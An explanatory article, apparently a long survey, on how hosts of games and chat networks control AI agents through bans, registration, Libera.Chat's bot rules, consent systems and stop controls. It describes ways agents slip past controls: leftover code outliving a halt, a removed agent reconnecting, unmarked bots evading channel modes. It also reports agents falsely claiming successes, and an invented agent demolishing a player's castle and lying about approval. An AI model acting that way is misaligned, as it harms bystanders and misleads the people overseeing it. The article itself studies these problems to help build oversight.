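# Kill switches, consent and visible constraints for AI agents in games and online platforms

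## AI agents in shared worlds and who can control them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to observe a world, choose actions and carry them out without a person choosing each one. A shared world is a game, virtual world, forum or chat network where one participant's actions affect others. Agents in these worlds now accompany players, run errands for their owners, post in channels and put up buildings. Most of the people around an agent did not launch it, and some do not know it is there. Kill switches, consent rules and visible limits are ways to give those people some say over what it does.

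Several parties influence what an agent does. A model provider supplies the AI model. The agent owner launches the agent and sets its task. The world operator runs the servers and sets the rules for everyone, while a host is in charge of one part of the world, such as a game server, a parcel of land or a channel. A bystander is anyone the agent affects or observes who neither launched it nor chose to deal with it.

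### One action, step by step

To move a character one square to the right, an agent's software first collects an observation, which may be a screenshot or text listing the character's position, health and surroundings. The model receives this observation with its instructions and some record of earlier events. It then outputs an action as text, which may be a key press, the name of a move or a short program. The client, the program that connects a participant to the game, turns that output into a request and sends it to the server.

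The rest of the process is ordinary multiplayer engineering that predates language models. *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, a tutorial on game networking, uses this same move as an example. The server's record has the character at position (10, 10). The client requests a move of one square to the right instead of reporting a new position, because a tampered client could report any position, including one on the far side of a wall. The server changes its record to (11, 10) and sends the new state to the clients, which draw it.

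Roblox's *Server authority model* describes this arrangement for a platform where users publish their own games. The server's record is the only one that counts, and Roblox also advises developers to check that inputs are plausible before processing them. To hide the network delay, each client immediately draws the expected result of its own player's input and corrects the picture if the server's record differs, so for a few frames a player's screen can show something that never happened.

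Once the new state goes out, everyone nearby sees the character move, the agent collects its next observation, and the loop starts again. A forum works similarly. The agent reads a thread, the model drafts a reply, the client submits it, the server checks that the account may post there, and the reply appears for every reader.

The server checks a request only against the rules of the game, which rarely cover what neighbouring players want. It rejects a client's claim to have ten thousand percent health, but it lets an agent take down somebody's wall one block at a time if each removal is legal. The check also does not show where a request came from, since a key press can arrive as the same message whether a person or a model produced it. A limit that the server enforces therefore holds whatever the model outputs, but the operator may still not know that a model is there.

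A single action by an agent can also be much larger than a key press. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents played by writing short programs and reading the text that came back. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, long enough for a character to walk somewhere and mine after one decision by the model. Code could also keep running past its program's time limit, so halting the model in a setup like this does not by itself halt the character. The agents wrote a counter to make such leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their programs refer to it.

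### Four kinds of agent

Agents in shared worlds differ in who launches them and how they connect to the world. Studios build some into the game. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names inZOI, a life simulation, and F.A.C.U.L., where players give a companion orders in plain language. The studio designs such a character and chooses the model behind it, so players at least know where to take complaints.

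Other agents belong to players. In the live game that Guo and colleagues describe, every character has a human owner who is online, and it vanishes when the owner disconnects. The studio still supplies the software, but there are now as many agent owners as players, and each character's actions affect everyone else in the room.

An outside agent enters a world through the same interface as any player. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is the clearest example. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) explains that the agent receives 720p video frames of the game and outputs text, which software converts into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses on any of 96 keys. It gets no hidden information from the game. The team trained it on research environments and commercial games such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Satisfactory, then tested it on games that were not in its training, including the Viking survival game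 ASKA. On the training games, it roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players, though it lagged in combat and resource gathering. Commercial games generally do not expose their internal state, so the researchers scored many of the tasks by running text recognition on the screen.

Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University who commented on the result in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, present this approach as an advantage for developers because the agent needs no source code, no changes to the game and no API (a channel that a program offers to other software). It should also make operators somewhat uneasy, because an agent can operate in a world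 whose makers never wrote a policy on agents, created an account type for them or opened a channel that they could now close.

Google DeepMind licensed the games it used, but the licence was a legal and commercial arrangement, and the agent's interface would work without it. SIMA 2 itself is unlikely to appear on a public server. In its announcement of the system, *SIMA 2* (2025), the company limited access to a small group of academics and game developers, and acknowledged that the agent had a short memory and trouble with precise control. Those limits applied to one system in late 2025, but any model that can read an image and send key presses quickly enough can use the same screen and keyboard interface.

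Teams run research agents to learn something, usually away from the public. The Minecraft agents played in a newly generated world with no human players, and Moufarek and Bolton's programme with the makers of EVE Online likewise begins on an offline copy of the game. The Minecraft agents had a one-paragraph instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They did so in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths, at a cost of about $520 at the model's introductory list price. This was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it gives no success rate. The agents didn't need a screen because Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, gave them the exact positions of the blocks and creatures around them, including blocks behind solid rock. Among human players, that would be a considerable advantage, and some would call it cheating.

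These kinds of agent can overlap. Anyone can download Mineflayer, and Faldor and colleagues mention two community projects that had recently reported dragon kills of their own. A research agent becomes an outside agent when someone connects it to a public server.

### What language models change

Games have long had automated characters. In *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, Bariach recalls the open-world games of past decades, whose characters kept repeating the same lines. The repetition was dull, but it meant a designer could read every line before release. Nobody can do this for an agent that composes its own speech, and players can draw it into subjects the studio never considered.

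Open-ended behaviour also makes an agent harder to tell from a person, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three types of agent. One took its plans from a language model, one had learned only by trial and reward, and one followed a behaviour tree, a fixed set of conditions and responses that a designer writes in advance. Nine participants picked the language-model agent as the most human-like, five picked the trial-and-reward agent and one picked the behaviour-tree agent. But no agent's average rating for human-likeness was above the neutral midpoint. With only 15 participants, the study is weak evidence that players find scripted agents easier to spot.

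The tasks are open-ended too. A traditional bot farms ore because somebody wrote an ore-farming routine. SIMA 2 chopped down a tree when shown an axe emoji and a tree emoji, and walked to a red house when the instruction described a house "colored like a ripe tomato". In the Minecraft run, the agents divided up the labour within the first hours, though nobody had programmed them to. An operator who wants to approve such an agent in advance therefore has no list of routines to check.

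Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Social scientists have long simulated populations of simple agents, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, but agents built on language models exchange natural language, so one agent can base its reasoning on another's false statement. *Project Sid* (2024), Altera.AL's early report on large groups of agents in Minecraft, gives a hypothetical example. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The part of Abby that produces chat agrees, but the part that chooses actions goes exploring instead, and Bob sets off to mine without the pickaxe he was promised. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Guo and colleagues still saw one character's failures spread through a room during early deployment of their game.

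In the Minecraft run, one agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. Another agent, one second after burning to death, reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. One agent's early warning about a quirk in the crafting tool led to a fix that appeared in 655 programs written by all four agents. The fix was correct, but a wrong one could have spread through the same shared notes.

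### Who holds which control

Each party to an agent's actions can stop only some things. The examples below are typical, but worlds differ in the tools they give hosts and players.

| Who | Can stop | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All use of its model by one customer | That customer's move to another provider, or to a model on the customer's own machine |
| Agent owner | The agent's software, in whatever world it is acting | Somebody else's agent in the same place |
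| World operator | The agent's account and connection throughout the world | The same agent's activity in another company's world |
| Host | The agent's presence on one server, parcel or channel | The agent's activity on the parcel next door |
| Player | The agent's messages on the player's own screen | The agent's digging and building around that player |

AI agents are much easier to control when one organisation holds several of these positions. Researchers could pause or stop the Minecraft agents at any moment from a live dashboard, though they had no reason to. Google DeepMind had made the model, launched the agents and set up the world they played in, so the researchers didn't need to ask another organisation. On a public server, the same four agents would have a separate owner, model provider and host, and the host might not know the other two. The laboratory's stop control is therefore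 weak evidence that anyone could use one quickly on a public server.

Players have the least control of the five, and bystanders are usually players. Muting an agent hides its chat only for the player who mutes it and doesn't change the agent's effects on the world.

### Four aims

People put controls on an agent to make it visible, bounded, accountable and interruptible. An agent is visible if those around it can tell that it is an agent and what it is doing. It is bounded if something other than the model's judgement restricts what it can do, where, how often or on whose instruction. It is accountable if somebody can trace its actions afterwards to a person who has to answer for them, and interruptible if a person can stop it from outside while it is acting.

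The Minecraft run did well on most of these. The researchers recorded every program, message and game event, and they could stop the agents. A program could control only its own character and could not start processes or write files. However, the agents that wrote the programs ran on cloud machines with web search and a command line. A world operator can limit what an agent does inside the world, but not what it does on its owner's machines. The run did not test visibility to strangers because none were present.

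The four can fail in different ways, as an invented incident shows. One evening on a building server, Ines launches an agent called Mason, tells it to clear ground for a road, and goes to bed. The route runs through a castle that Tom has spent three weeks on, and by midnight Mason has torn down the east wall.

If Mason is not visible as an agent, Tom mistakes the character for a vandal, argues with it in chat for ten minutes and calls in friends to wreck whatever it has built. If Mason is not bounded, meaning no rule confines it to Ines's own plot, the server's record shows no violation because every block was removed through a legal request.

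Interruptibility can fail even when Tom knows that Mason is an agent and that Ines owns it. The host removes Mason from the server, but its software reconnects ten seconds later. Ines is asleep, and Mason breaks more of the castle while the other players watch. If accountability fails, Tom may not notice until morning. By then Mason has gone, and its account is only one day old. The log lists several hundred broken blocks but doesn't record the agent's owner or instructions, so Tom has nobody to ask to restore his wall.

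A label over Mason's head would have spared Tom the argument, but neither the label nor a flawless log would have protected the wall. A boundary around Ines's plot would have protected it, but would not have restricted Mason's chat, so the agent could still have told Tom, wrongly, that the host had approved the road.

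## Deciding whether and where an agent may enter

Before anyone draws a boundary round Ines's plot, the host of that building server has to decide whether Mason may be there at all. A host can, from least to most open, ban agents, send them to a world of their own, test them on an offline copy, confine them to marked places, admit them after registration, or let anyone bring one. Much depends on what the host can check, because some rules work well only if someone can spot agents, and others only if owners are honest.

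### Bans

A ban is easy to state and lets a host remove an agent without first showing that it did harm. It suits places where people come for human company, and competitive games where software that mines ore all night would devalue other players' effort. EVE Online, a space game whose players all share one economy, banned bots for years.

Agents are hard to detect because their key presses can look just like a person's to the server. The game director of EVE Frontier, a newer game from the same studio, considers detection and enforcement an endless arms race that takes engineers away from making the game, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier's game director is thinking about AI agents*. He would rather make automation less worthwhile. His example is multi-boxing, where one person plays several accounts at once. The studio doesn't ban it, but has made piloting and combat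 so demanding that a player can't look away from one ship to fly another. Fuel costs and unreliable scans apply to people and software alike.

The multi-boxing answer probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. A person has limited attention, but an owner who wants to fly four ships can launch four agents. Fuel and poor information would still constrain the agents. BlockchainGamer.biz calls the whole approach more a manifesto than a blueprint, which seems fair for a game still in development.

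A ban also gives owners who would have registered their agents a reason to hide them. Some will keep their agents out, and others will run them without telling the host. If the host is poor at detecting agents, it may end up with fewer of them but know less about those that remain.

### A world for agents only

SpaceMolt is an online space game only for AI agents. Ian Langworth, an app developer, made it in early 2026 after watching agents gather on Moltbook, a forum for them. An owner connects an agent to the server, and the agent asks which faction to join, then plays on its own. The game advances in ten-second steps and allows an agent one action per step (PC Gamer, *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*, 2026), so an agent can take at most 8,640 actions a day. People can follow events on a map, through activity tickers and on a Discord server.

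The argument for a game world reserved for agents is that an agent can damage only other agents' property, not a human player's. Bug.hr's *AI agenti dobili su vlastiti svemirski MMO* cites an early Ars Technica count of 51 agents across 505 star systems. With so few agents, most of them mining and exploring, they seldom disturbed even each other.

For the same reason, SpaceMolt gives almost no evidence about how an agent would behave among people. Agents may even learn the wrong habit from its instructions, which tell them to keep a captain's log for their owners but not to ask those owners for guidance once play has begun. That is harmless in a game without human players, but on a building server, players would want an agent to ask before it takes down a castle.

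The separation between agents and human players is also imperfect. PC Gamer notes that Moltbook had no real way to stop people from posing as agents. Any agents-only world has to tell people and agents apart, just as a game that bans agents does. Separation also does not guarantee that anyone understands the world the agents enter. Langworth told Ars Technica that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote all 59,000 lines of the game's source code and that he had not looked at them. He has Claude Code investigate bug reports, then write and deploy fixes automatically. He acknowledged that the game might contain features he does not know about. An owner who connects an agent to such a server also takes a risk, particularly if the agent can reach the owner's files.

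### Offline copies and the EVE programme

Researchers can test an agent in a real game without exposing players to it by running an offline copy. Google DeepMind chose this approach for the first stage of its work with Fenris Creations, the EVE Online studio called CCP Games until 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* reports that DeepMind took a minority stake in the studio and runs the game on a local server to study long-term planning, memory and continual learning. In *A New Era* (2026), Fenris Creations assured players that the initial research would have no connection to Tranquility, the live server.

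Testing an agent in a simulator built from past game data protects players completely, but it doesn't show how they would react. According to Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, Anthropic built a simulator that replayed past buy and sell orders from EVE Online, so that its models could trade without touching the real players' economy. Each agent started with 3 billion ISK, the game's currency. Over nine simulated two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43%, against about 4% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the people behind those orders never saw the agent and could not undercut it, so the 43% is probably higher than the same agent would earn on the live market. The experiment also doesn't show how the agent would affect other traders there.

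In the second stage, Moufarek and Bolton plan to move from the offline copy to EVE Frontier, where they want to study how humans and agents can coexist in a persistent world. Players can program structures that change how the game works, so agents must also adapt to new rules. Fenris Creations (2026) describes the aim as a live proving ground where researchers can observe autonomous agents alongside real people, with real consequences. The company hired a former Icelandic minister, Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir, to lead partnerships with laboratories, universities and policymakers. In PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships*, she argues that decision-makers badly need evidence of how these systems behave, and that EVE Frontier can produce it because everyone shares one economy and actions have lasting consequences.

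For now, those consequences last until the next reset. EVE Frontier is an alpha version, and the studio planned to wipe all progress in December 2026, according to PlayGround.ru's *Авторы EVE Frontier объяснили отказ от выхода в Steam нехваткой контента*. One of its developers conceded that it was barely a full game yet, with almost no tools for combat between players. It is a fairly sensible place for a first encounter with agents, since a reset also clears any damage they do to the economy. It is a weaker stand-in for EVE Online, where players have built fortunes and grudges for more than twenty years. EVE Frontier's players are also customers, thousands of whom have paid between $40 and $99 for access.

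The studio announced a 320 km race for AI pilots in EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* and had run it by the end of October 2026. A race can show whether an agent flies well, but not how it treats other pilots in a shared economy.

The last stage is the live games, EVE Online and the shooter EVE Vanguard. Moufarek and Bolton say they would consider it "only when capabilities are mature", and then to enrich human play. The order of the stages and the isolation of the first are public, but Moufarek and Bolton do not define maturity, set a test or date for moving on, name who decides, or describe a result that would send agents back a stage.

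The one condition they give concerns capability, which may not be what EVE Online players should worry about. An agent that trades brilliantly could corner a market, while one that trades badly loses its owner's money. A host who copies the staged approach would do better to set conditions about control. For example, the next stage might open only after the agents have passed a set number of surprise shutdown drills and the host has traced every disputed action in a month to the responsible agent's owner.

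### Marked places

A host can also let agents mix with people only in places labeled as open to agents, such as one of several servers, a district of a map or a chat channel. People who dislike agents can then go elsewhere, but this is a real choice only if the other places are comparable. If the agents' server has the good market or the active community, people who avoid the server miss out on those.

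Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run chat network for free-software projects, has worked out this option in unusual detail. It runs on IRC, a text-chat system divided into channels, each run by its own operators. At first, Libera.Chat had only an informal etiquette, which permitted language models to read and post, asked that people be told about them, and required anyone running an interactive bot in someone else's channel to get permission. In May 2026 the network's general meeting unanimously replaced this with a binding policy, whose text appears in *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* by moonmoon (2026).

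The policy treats every channel as closed to language models until its operators open it. Telling people that a model is already there does not count as permission. A channel topic that invites models in, set by a named operator, counts as both permission and disclosure, so the topic line shows where models are allowed. The bot's owner must personally request admission and may not have a model write the request. The owner, or another person who has agreed to stand in, must be present in each channel the bot joins. Someone who is unwelcome on the network can't return as the owner of a bot.

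Libera.Chat treats any processing of a channel's content by a model as public logging, even if the model never posts. Its *Network policies* require the channel owners' authorisation and a notice to users for public logging. This also applies to a model running on its owner's computer, because staff have no reasonable way to verify that the text stays there.

The most useful rule for other hosts is Libera.Chat's assumption, as moonmoon records it, that a bot run by a language model may at some point take any action its software allows, whatever its prompt contains. Suppose an owner installs a bot whose software includes a command for joining channels and instructs the model never to use it. Libera.Chat staff would still treat it as a bot that may join channels without permission, which the policy forbids. The owner can fix this by removing the command, but not by improving the instructions.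 A host applying the rule to Mason would disregard Ines's order to clear only the road and check whether the software could break blocks anywhere else.

By July 2026 people were still connecting agents built with the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes, and several had emailed staff to suggest that the policy did not cover their software. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that the meeting reaffirmed that the network should ban agent software that can "wander", or move around the network by itself, citing earlier agents that had caused trouble for their own administrators. The meeting declined to name offending programs in the policy because staff believed that agents and their owners tend to treat anything missing from a list of examples as exempt.

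The current guidance is stricter in tone than the policy. Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the policy as broadly incompatible with agent frameworks, meaning any connection where the model could take an action that no human initiated. A bot that answers when somebody addresses it, in a channel that invited it, can still comply. The rule surely excludes some agents that would have behaved well, but owners can check whether they comply before they connect, and staff don't have to predict how a model will behave. The July emails suggest that the rule still needs enforcement, though nobody at the meeting gave a count of violations.

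### Tying the label to admission

Libera.Chat has since added a technical check. Its bot mode lets a client mark itself as a bot, and other people's clients can show the mark. If a channel has mode +B set, the server refuses entry to marked bots unless the channel's operators have exempted them. Once inside, a bot still cannot post until an operator gives it "voice", a status that permits speech in a restricted channel, or makes it an operator. A client also can't switch bot mode on or off while it is in a channel, so a bot cannot join with the mark and then remove it to start talking.

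When both modes are on, seeing a marked bot is good evidence that somebody let it in, whereas a label alone would show only that it was a bot.

Bot mode was not yet available at the July 2026 meeting, but both it and +B were live by late November. In *New And Upcoming Features*, by a contributor who uses the name She, the network "highly" recommends bot mode to bot owners and +B to channel operators, but requires neither. The July meeting leaned towards making bot mode compulsory for bots that post model-written text, then postponed the question to January 2027, along with any change to the language-model policy. That policy already requires some kind of clear label and a way to reach the owner. Bot mode supplies the label but does not indicate who is responsible for the bot.

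A bot that never sets the mode can still enter, because +B stops only clients that have declared themselves. An owner who follows the recommendation therefore faces a check that a careless or dishonest owner avoids. Making the mode compulsory would not keep unmarked bots out, but it would give staff a simple reason to remove any they find.

### Admission after registration

Second Life, a virtual world where users own land and build on it, allows automated avatars almost everywhere, subject to conditions. Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, applies its *Scripted Agent Policy* to any program that automates access through the interfaces made for Second Life's own viewer, whether or not the program uses a language model. Anyone whose account operates primarily as such an agent must declare it on a status page. Linden Lab wants these declarations to make its account statistics and search results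 more accurate. Because the rule says "primarily", an owner who plays in person all day and hands the avatar to an agent at night could argue that the account needs no declaration.

Registration here is a declaration, with no test or approval. The policy relies on a few specific prohibitions, each aimed at a known abuse:

- **Messages.** All the agents of one user share a cap of 5,000 messages a day, so launching more agents does not raise it. Chat, private messages, item offers, group notices and invitations all use up the communications capacity that the cap protects. For group messages the policy looks at how many people receive them, so a single notice to a group of 6,000 would break it.
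- **Land.** Owners may not use agents to automate purchases on the Mainland, the land that Linden Lab itself owns. Some had used them to grab parcels on sale below market value before a person could react.
- **Search ranking.** Second Life scores each parcel by the minutes visitors spend there, and owners may not park agents on a parcel to inflate its score.
- **Privacy.** Agents may not get round the settings that control who can message a resident, see whether they are online or discover where they are.

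The cap of 5,000 messages in 24 hours is generous, averaging about three and a half a minute. It protects the servers' capacity but would not protect a resident who received all 5,000. Its main merit is that it applies to the owner, because a limit on each account would do little to stop someone with forty accounts.

Enforcement starts when a resident notices a violation and files an abuse report under "Disturbing the Peace". Linden Lab's governance team investigates and can suspend or close the account, and the owner can appeal. This works tolerably for visible nuisances, such as a crowd of stuck avatars at a welcome area, but much less well for an agent that quietly records who is online, because the affected residents see nothing to report. The process is also slow by design, and the seller in a land purchase may have lost money by the time an investigator looks at it.

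English Wikipedia tests declared bots before admitting them. A bot's owner files a public request describing the task, and other editors can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, may then authorise a trial with a limited number of edits or days. If the trial edits are satisfactory, the group approves the bot for that task. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions, goes beyond its approved task or starts work without approval.

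Unlike a form on a status page, the trial gives the community some evidence of what the bot does before it runs at full speed. It suits an encyclopedia especially well because editors can inspect and reverse every change. But it was made for bots with a fixed routine, whose later edits resemble those in the trial. An agent that composes its own edits may behave well throughout the trial but badly on an article unlike any it has seen. Its owner can also replace its model without changing the account name. A host who uses this procedure for AI agents should approve a specific combination of model, instructions and tools, and require a new trial when any of them changes.

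### Open entry

Some platforms let bots in and remove those that misbehave. EsperNet, another IRC network, welcomes well-behaved bots, advises asking a channel's operator first, and may remove offenders without warning. It also prohibits channels whose main purpose is for bots to talk to each other. Libera.Chat has a similar rule against using its network as a relay between bots.

Open entry takes a host almost no effort to run and lets hobbyists try things without paperwork. It may be enough in a chat channel, where an unwanted message scrolls away and an operator can eject the bot within seconds. It fails when the damage remains after the agent is gone. The host could remove Mason for breaking a wall, but the wall would still be broken, and Ines could return under a new account.

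### A procedure for a host

A host can settle most cases by working through these steps in order.

1. **List what the agent's software can do in this world.** Ignore the prompt and the owner's intentions. If the owner can't supply the list, refuse entry.
2. **Find the worst item on the list and ask whether the host could undo it.** If not, remove that ability, or keep the agent on an offline copy.
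3. **Ask what people come to the place for.** If they come for human company or a fair contest, ban agents there and, if there is demand, open a separate server.
4. **Get the name of an owner who can be reached while the agent is running.** Ines was asleep, so Mason should have been offline.
5. **Admit the agent to one marked place for a fixed trial.** Write down beforehand what would extend the trial and what would end it.
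6. **Put the approval where the server can check it.** A list of permitted accounts for that place will do. Repeat the trial after any change of model, instructions or tools.
7. **Remove undeclared agents on discovery, whether or not they have done harm.** Otherwise owners who register carry a burden that the others escape.

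## Getting consent from the people affected

The host of the building server can admit Mason, but cannot consent on Tom's behalf to Mason talking to him, recording what he says or enrolling him in an experiment. Likewise, a channel operator can let a bot join, but the people in the channel still decide these things for themselves.

Those decisions require four separate consents, and none implies another. Tom may enjoy trading bricks with Mason and still object to Ines keeping the transcript. A player who agrees to a research match hasn't agreed to let the laboratory copy her voice. The terms below are a reasonable default for each.

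| Consent to | Who must be asked | When | How refusal works | How withdrawal works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interact with an agent | The person it addresses or acts on | Before the first such act | The act doesn't happen | Walking away or one command ends it at once |
| Be observed or recorded | Everyone the agent can see or hear | Before recording, and again for each newcomer | The agent leaves that person out, or a comparable place without recording is open | Recording stops and the owner deletes what is stored |
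| Be a research subject | Each participant, plus a parent for a child | Before any data collection | The person plays as usual, outside the study | The person leaves at any time and can have data deleted up to an announced date |
| Have a voice or likeness used | The person it belongs to, or the estate | Before anyone makes the copy, for each kind of use | No copy, and the character gets another voice | No new material; the contract settles what happens to released work |

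Silence should count as refusal in every row. Consent to observation is the hardest to get, because an agent may pass fifty people in a minute and can't sensibly stop to ask each of them.

### Who decides what happens to a character

Text-based worlds, where players type what their characters do and everyone in the room reads it, had rules about consent to interaction decades before AI agents arrived. Raph Koster contrasts two traditions in *Consent systems*. In a MUD, typically a game of killing monsters, the player who acts also decides the result. If someone types a command to lick Bob, everyone in the room reads that he has licked Bob, and Bob's player can't refuse. In a MUSH, a world built for role-play, the target decides. One player writes that Reginald brings up an arm to lean on Nidonocu, then waits for Nidonocu's player to accept the arm or step aside. The rules of one such world,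 Arx, let players control what their characters attempt but not the consequences.

Koster attributes the difference to why people play. MUD characters die all the time, and players treat a lick as a joke. MUSH players tend to treat their characters as extensions of themselves, so a stranger's lick in the middle of a Regency ball is a real intrusion.

Koster automated the MUSH rule in Metaplace, a graphical social world, after players demanded hugs. Suppose Buffy wants to hug Bob:

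1. Buffy enters the command, and Bob receives a pop-up with her request.
2. If Bob rejects it or lets it time out, nothing happens.
3. If he accepts, the software walks Buffy to a calculated spot beside him.
4. Bob's character turns to face hers and the outstretched arms overlap, which looks like a hug.
5. Any movement by either player ends it.

An agent's request could go through the same steps, provided the server holds it and carries out the act only after Bob accepts. For agents, one refusal should also block further requests until Bob lifts the block, because software can ask every ten seconds all evening, while a person would probably give up after two refusals.

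A reader who worked on an adult-themed MUD around 2000 described a more graded system in the comments under Koster's essay, with seven levels of permission ranging from a blocked enemy to unrestricted contact. Strangers started with no contact allowed. If a player tried something one level above the current permission, the software turned it into an offer. It rejected anything higher, to stop people from using offers to harass others. Players could also set a level for a whole guild and make exceptions for individuals. A host today could add AI agents as a group, so that a player could allow them only formal contact but make an exception for one helpful shopkeeper.

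Another commenter jokingly asked whether a robber would have to request consent before threatening to kill somebody for his gold. The objection is fair, because players in a combat game can't ask permission for each ambush. Someone suggested in reply that joining Ultima Online more or less implied consent to attacks by other players, though not to other things. A host should therefore write down what entry implies and require a request for anything else. For example, joining Tom's server doesn't imply consent to demolition, because nobody joins a building server expecting to lose a castle.

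### LambdaMOO, where a program gave the consent

*A Rape in Cyberspace* (Julian Dibbell, The Village Voice, 1993) describes LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual mansion that lacked such a rule. Residents could write programs for it, and one of these, the "voodoo doll", made other people's characters appear to do things their users had not written.

On a Monday night in March 1993, the player behind a character called Mr. Bungle used the doll in the crowded living room to make other characters appear to take part in sexual acts and injure themselves, while their players read about it on their screens. Somebody ejected him from the room, but the doll also worked from a distance. He continued until a veteran player called Zippy used a virtual gun to trap him in a cage.

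There was no physical contact, and most of the people involved were students at keyboards, but the woman who played the character legba later told Dibbell that she had been crying as she wrote her public complaint. Some residents thought players should protect themselves with defensive software. Like muting, such a filter would have hidden the text only from the player who used it, and everyone else in the room could still have read it.

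Legba asked for Mr. Bungle's account to be deleted. Within about a day, as many as 50 players supported her and about a dozen opposed the deletion. Only the administrators, known as wizards, could delete an account. Four months earlier, tired of settling quarrels, they had announced that they would only carry out the community's decisions, but the community had no procedure for making them. Some residents pointed out that no rule forbade what Mr. Bungle had done, while others wanted the wizards to take charge again. In the end, one wizard deleted the account on his own authority.

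Pavel Curtis, LambdaMOO's main creator, then set up a system of petitions and ballots. Once a petition had ten signatures, a wizard checked whether it was feasible and lawful, according to Stanford University. Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo* adds that a petition went to a ballot once its support reached 5% of the average total vote on earlier ballots. Voting lasted two weeks, and a proposal needed a two-to-one majority to pass. Residents used the system to introduce a command that temporarily disconnected disruptive guests.

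Two weeks is a reasonable time for choosing rules but too long for stopping an attack. A vote also can't give consent on an individual's behalf. Legba herself wrote that voodoo dolls were mostly amusing, and a two-to-one majority might well have kept them. Under the MUSH rule, residents could have kept the dolls without a vote, because a doll would have worked only on characters whose players had accepted it.

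### Bystanders whom an agent sees and hears

A person can decline a hug from an agent and still be part of its input. If the agent's model runs on a provider's machines, that person's words or image also leave the virtual world to be processed there.

A person who relies on an agent can have a strong claim to use it even when the people around them haven't consented. *Beyond Scene Description* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of agents to help blind people take part in virtual lectures, meetings and shops. One agent would tell the user that Sara, on the right, is speaking to her. Another would remember places and earlier interactions. The paper acknowledges that the agents would process the speech, gestures and positions of people who haven't consented and may not know. The system is only a design, without a prototype or a user study, but it raises a real conflict between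 the user's access and other people's consent. If one classmate's refusal could switch the assistant off, a blind student would lose access to a lecture that everyone else can see. It would be better to let the assistant describe what is visible to anyone in the room, and require consent before it stores a classmate's words or uses them for anything else.

Second Life's rules partly rely on notice in place of consent. Linden Lab's *Residents' privacy rights* forbids remote monitoring of conversations without the knowledge or consent of everyone involved, and advises people who need to record to post a clearly visible sign. If somebody complains, the abuse team judges whether the notice was sufficient. Linden Lab's *Community Standards* prohibits remote monitoring without a participant's consent, which seems stricter, since a resident who walks past a sign knows about the recording but may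 not have agreed to it. A sign also works much better for a fixed spot than for an agent that follows its owner from club to club. The rules don't protect bystanders whose chat is posted on outside websites, because Linden Lab treats such posting as beyond the scope of its terms.

Libera.Chat's original etiquette for language models suggested notices that other platforms could adopt more easily. They could appear in a channel's topic, in a message to each person who enters, or as a prefix on every line the bot writes. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the conversation needed permission beforehand, a stricter requirement than the one for reading it.

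#### Second Life's AI characters

Linden Lab's Character Designer let Second Life residents give an AI-driven character a backstory and personality and run it through a second account. It used technology from Convai, an outside firm. Linden Lab announced the tool on 18 December 2024 and had suspended it by 21 December, according to modemworld.me's *Linden Lab leverage Convai for AI character generation in Second Life* (2024). Some sources date the pause to January 2025, when reports of it were still appearing.

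Hundreds of forum posts appeared between Linden Lab's announcement of its AI Character Designer and its decision to pause it. SL Newser's *Linden Lab Announces Then Pauses AI Character Designer* (2025) records two main objections. Residents feared that the characters would expose private chats, and prospective owners disliked being responsible for whatever a stranger could get an AI shop assistant to say. Linden Lab replied that it controlled the data pipeline, used conversations only to return a response, and did not sell them, share them or train models on them. These assurances about data use don't give bystanders a way to refuse.

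The Character Designer came back on 24 February 2025. The most visible change was that all three paid membership tiers could use it, not just the most expensive one, as modemworld.me's *Linden Lab announces March 2025 Community Round Table* (2025) reports. Linden Lab's *Getting Started with the AI Character Designer* described a personal companion that would interact mostly with its owner, and listed public characters, such as shop greeters, as coming soon. The owner chose whether the character could answer other people or start conversations with them. Switching the character on registered its account as a scripted agent, and region owners could bar scripted agents. The guide doesn't identify which of these settings were new.

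Owners could restrain their own characters and regions could keep them out, but passers-by were not asked for consent. At a town hall in April 2025, residents pressed for more control, and one asked when Mainland landholders would be able to ban bots as private estate owners could. Philip Rosedale, Second Life's founder, said that Linden Lab intended to improve moderation controls there. modemworld.me's *Sous les Oliviers in Second Life* (2025) also reports him saying that Linden Lab would not admit the characters by decree to Bellisseria, a residential area whose covenant bans bots, but was open to a vote if residents wanted one. A vote is a decent way to settle a neighbourhood's rules, but residents on the losing side would still need a way to stop the characters from talking to them.

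Not everyone wanted fewer characters. One café owner at the town hall said hers was popular, clearly marked and easy to avoid, and that some visitors sought it out. Visitors who don't want to chat with it can refuse by sitting at another table.

On 1 September 2025 Linden Lab paused the project again. Existing characters stopped working, and the company did not keep them or their memory, according to modemworld.me's *LL announce a pause in the current SL AI character designer project* (2025). Any bystanders' remarks that had ended up in a character's memory were therefore completely withdrawn. Owners also lost their characters, and a user of 18 years wrote that he planned to cancel his memberships over the pause.

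### Research on players who don't know which opponent is the AI

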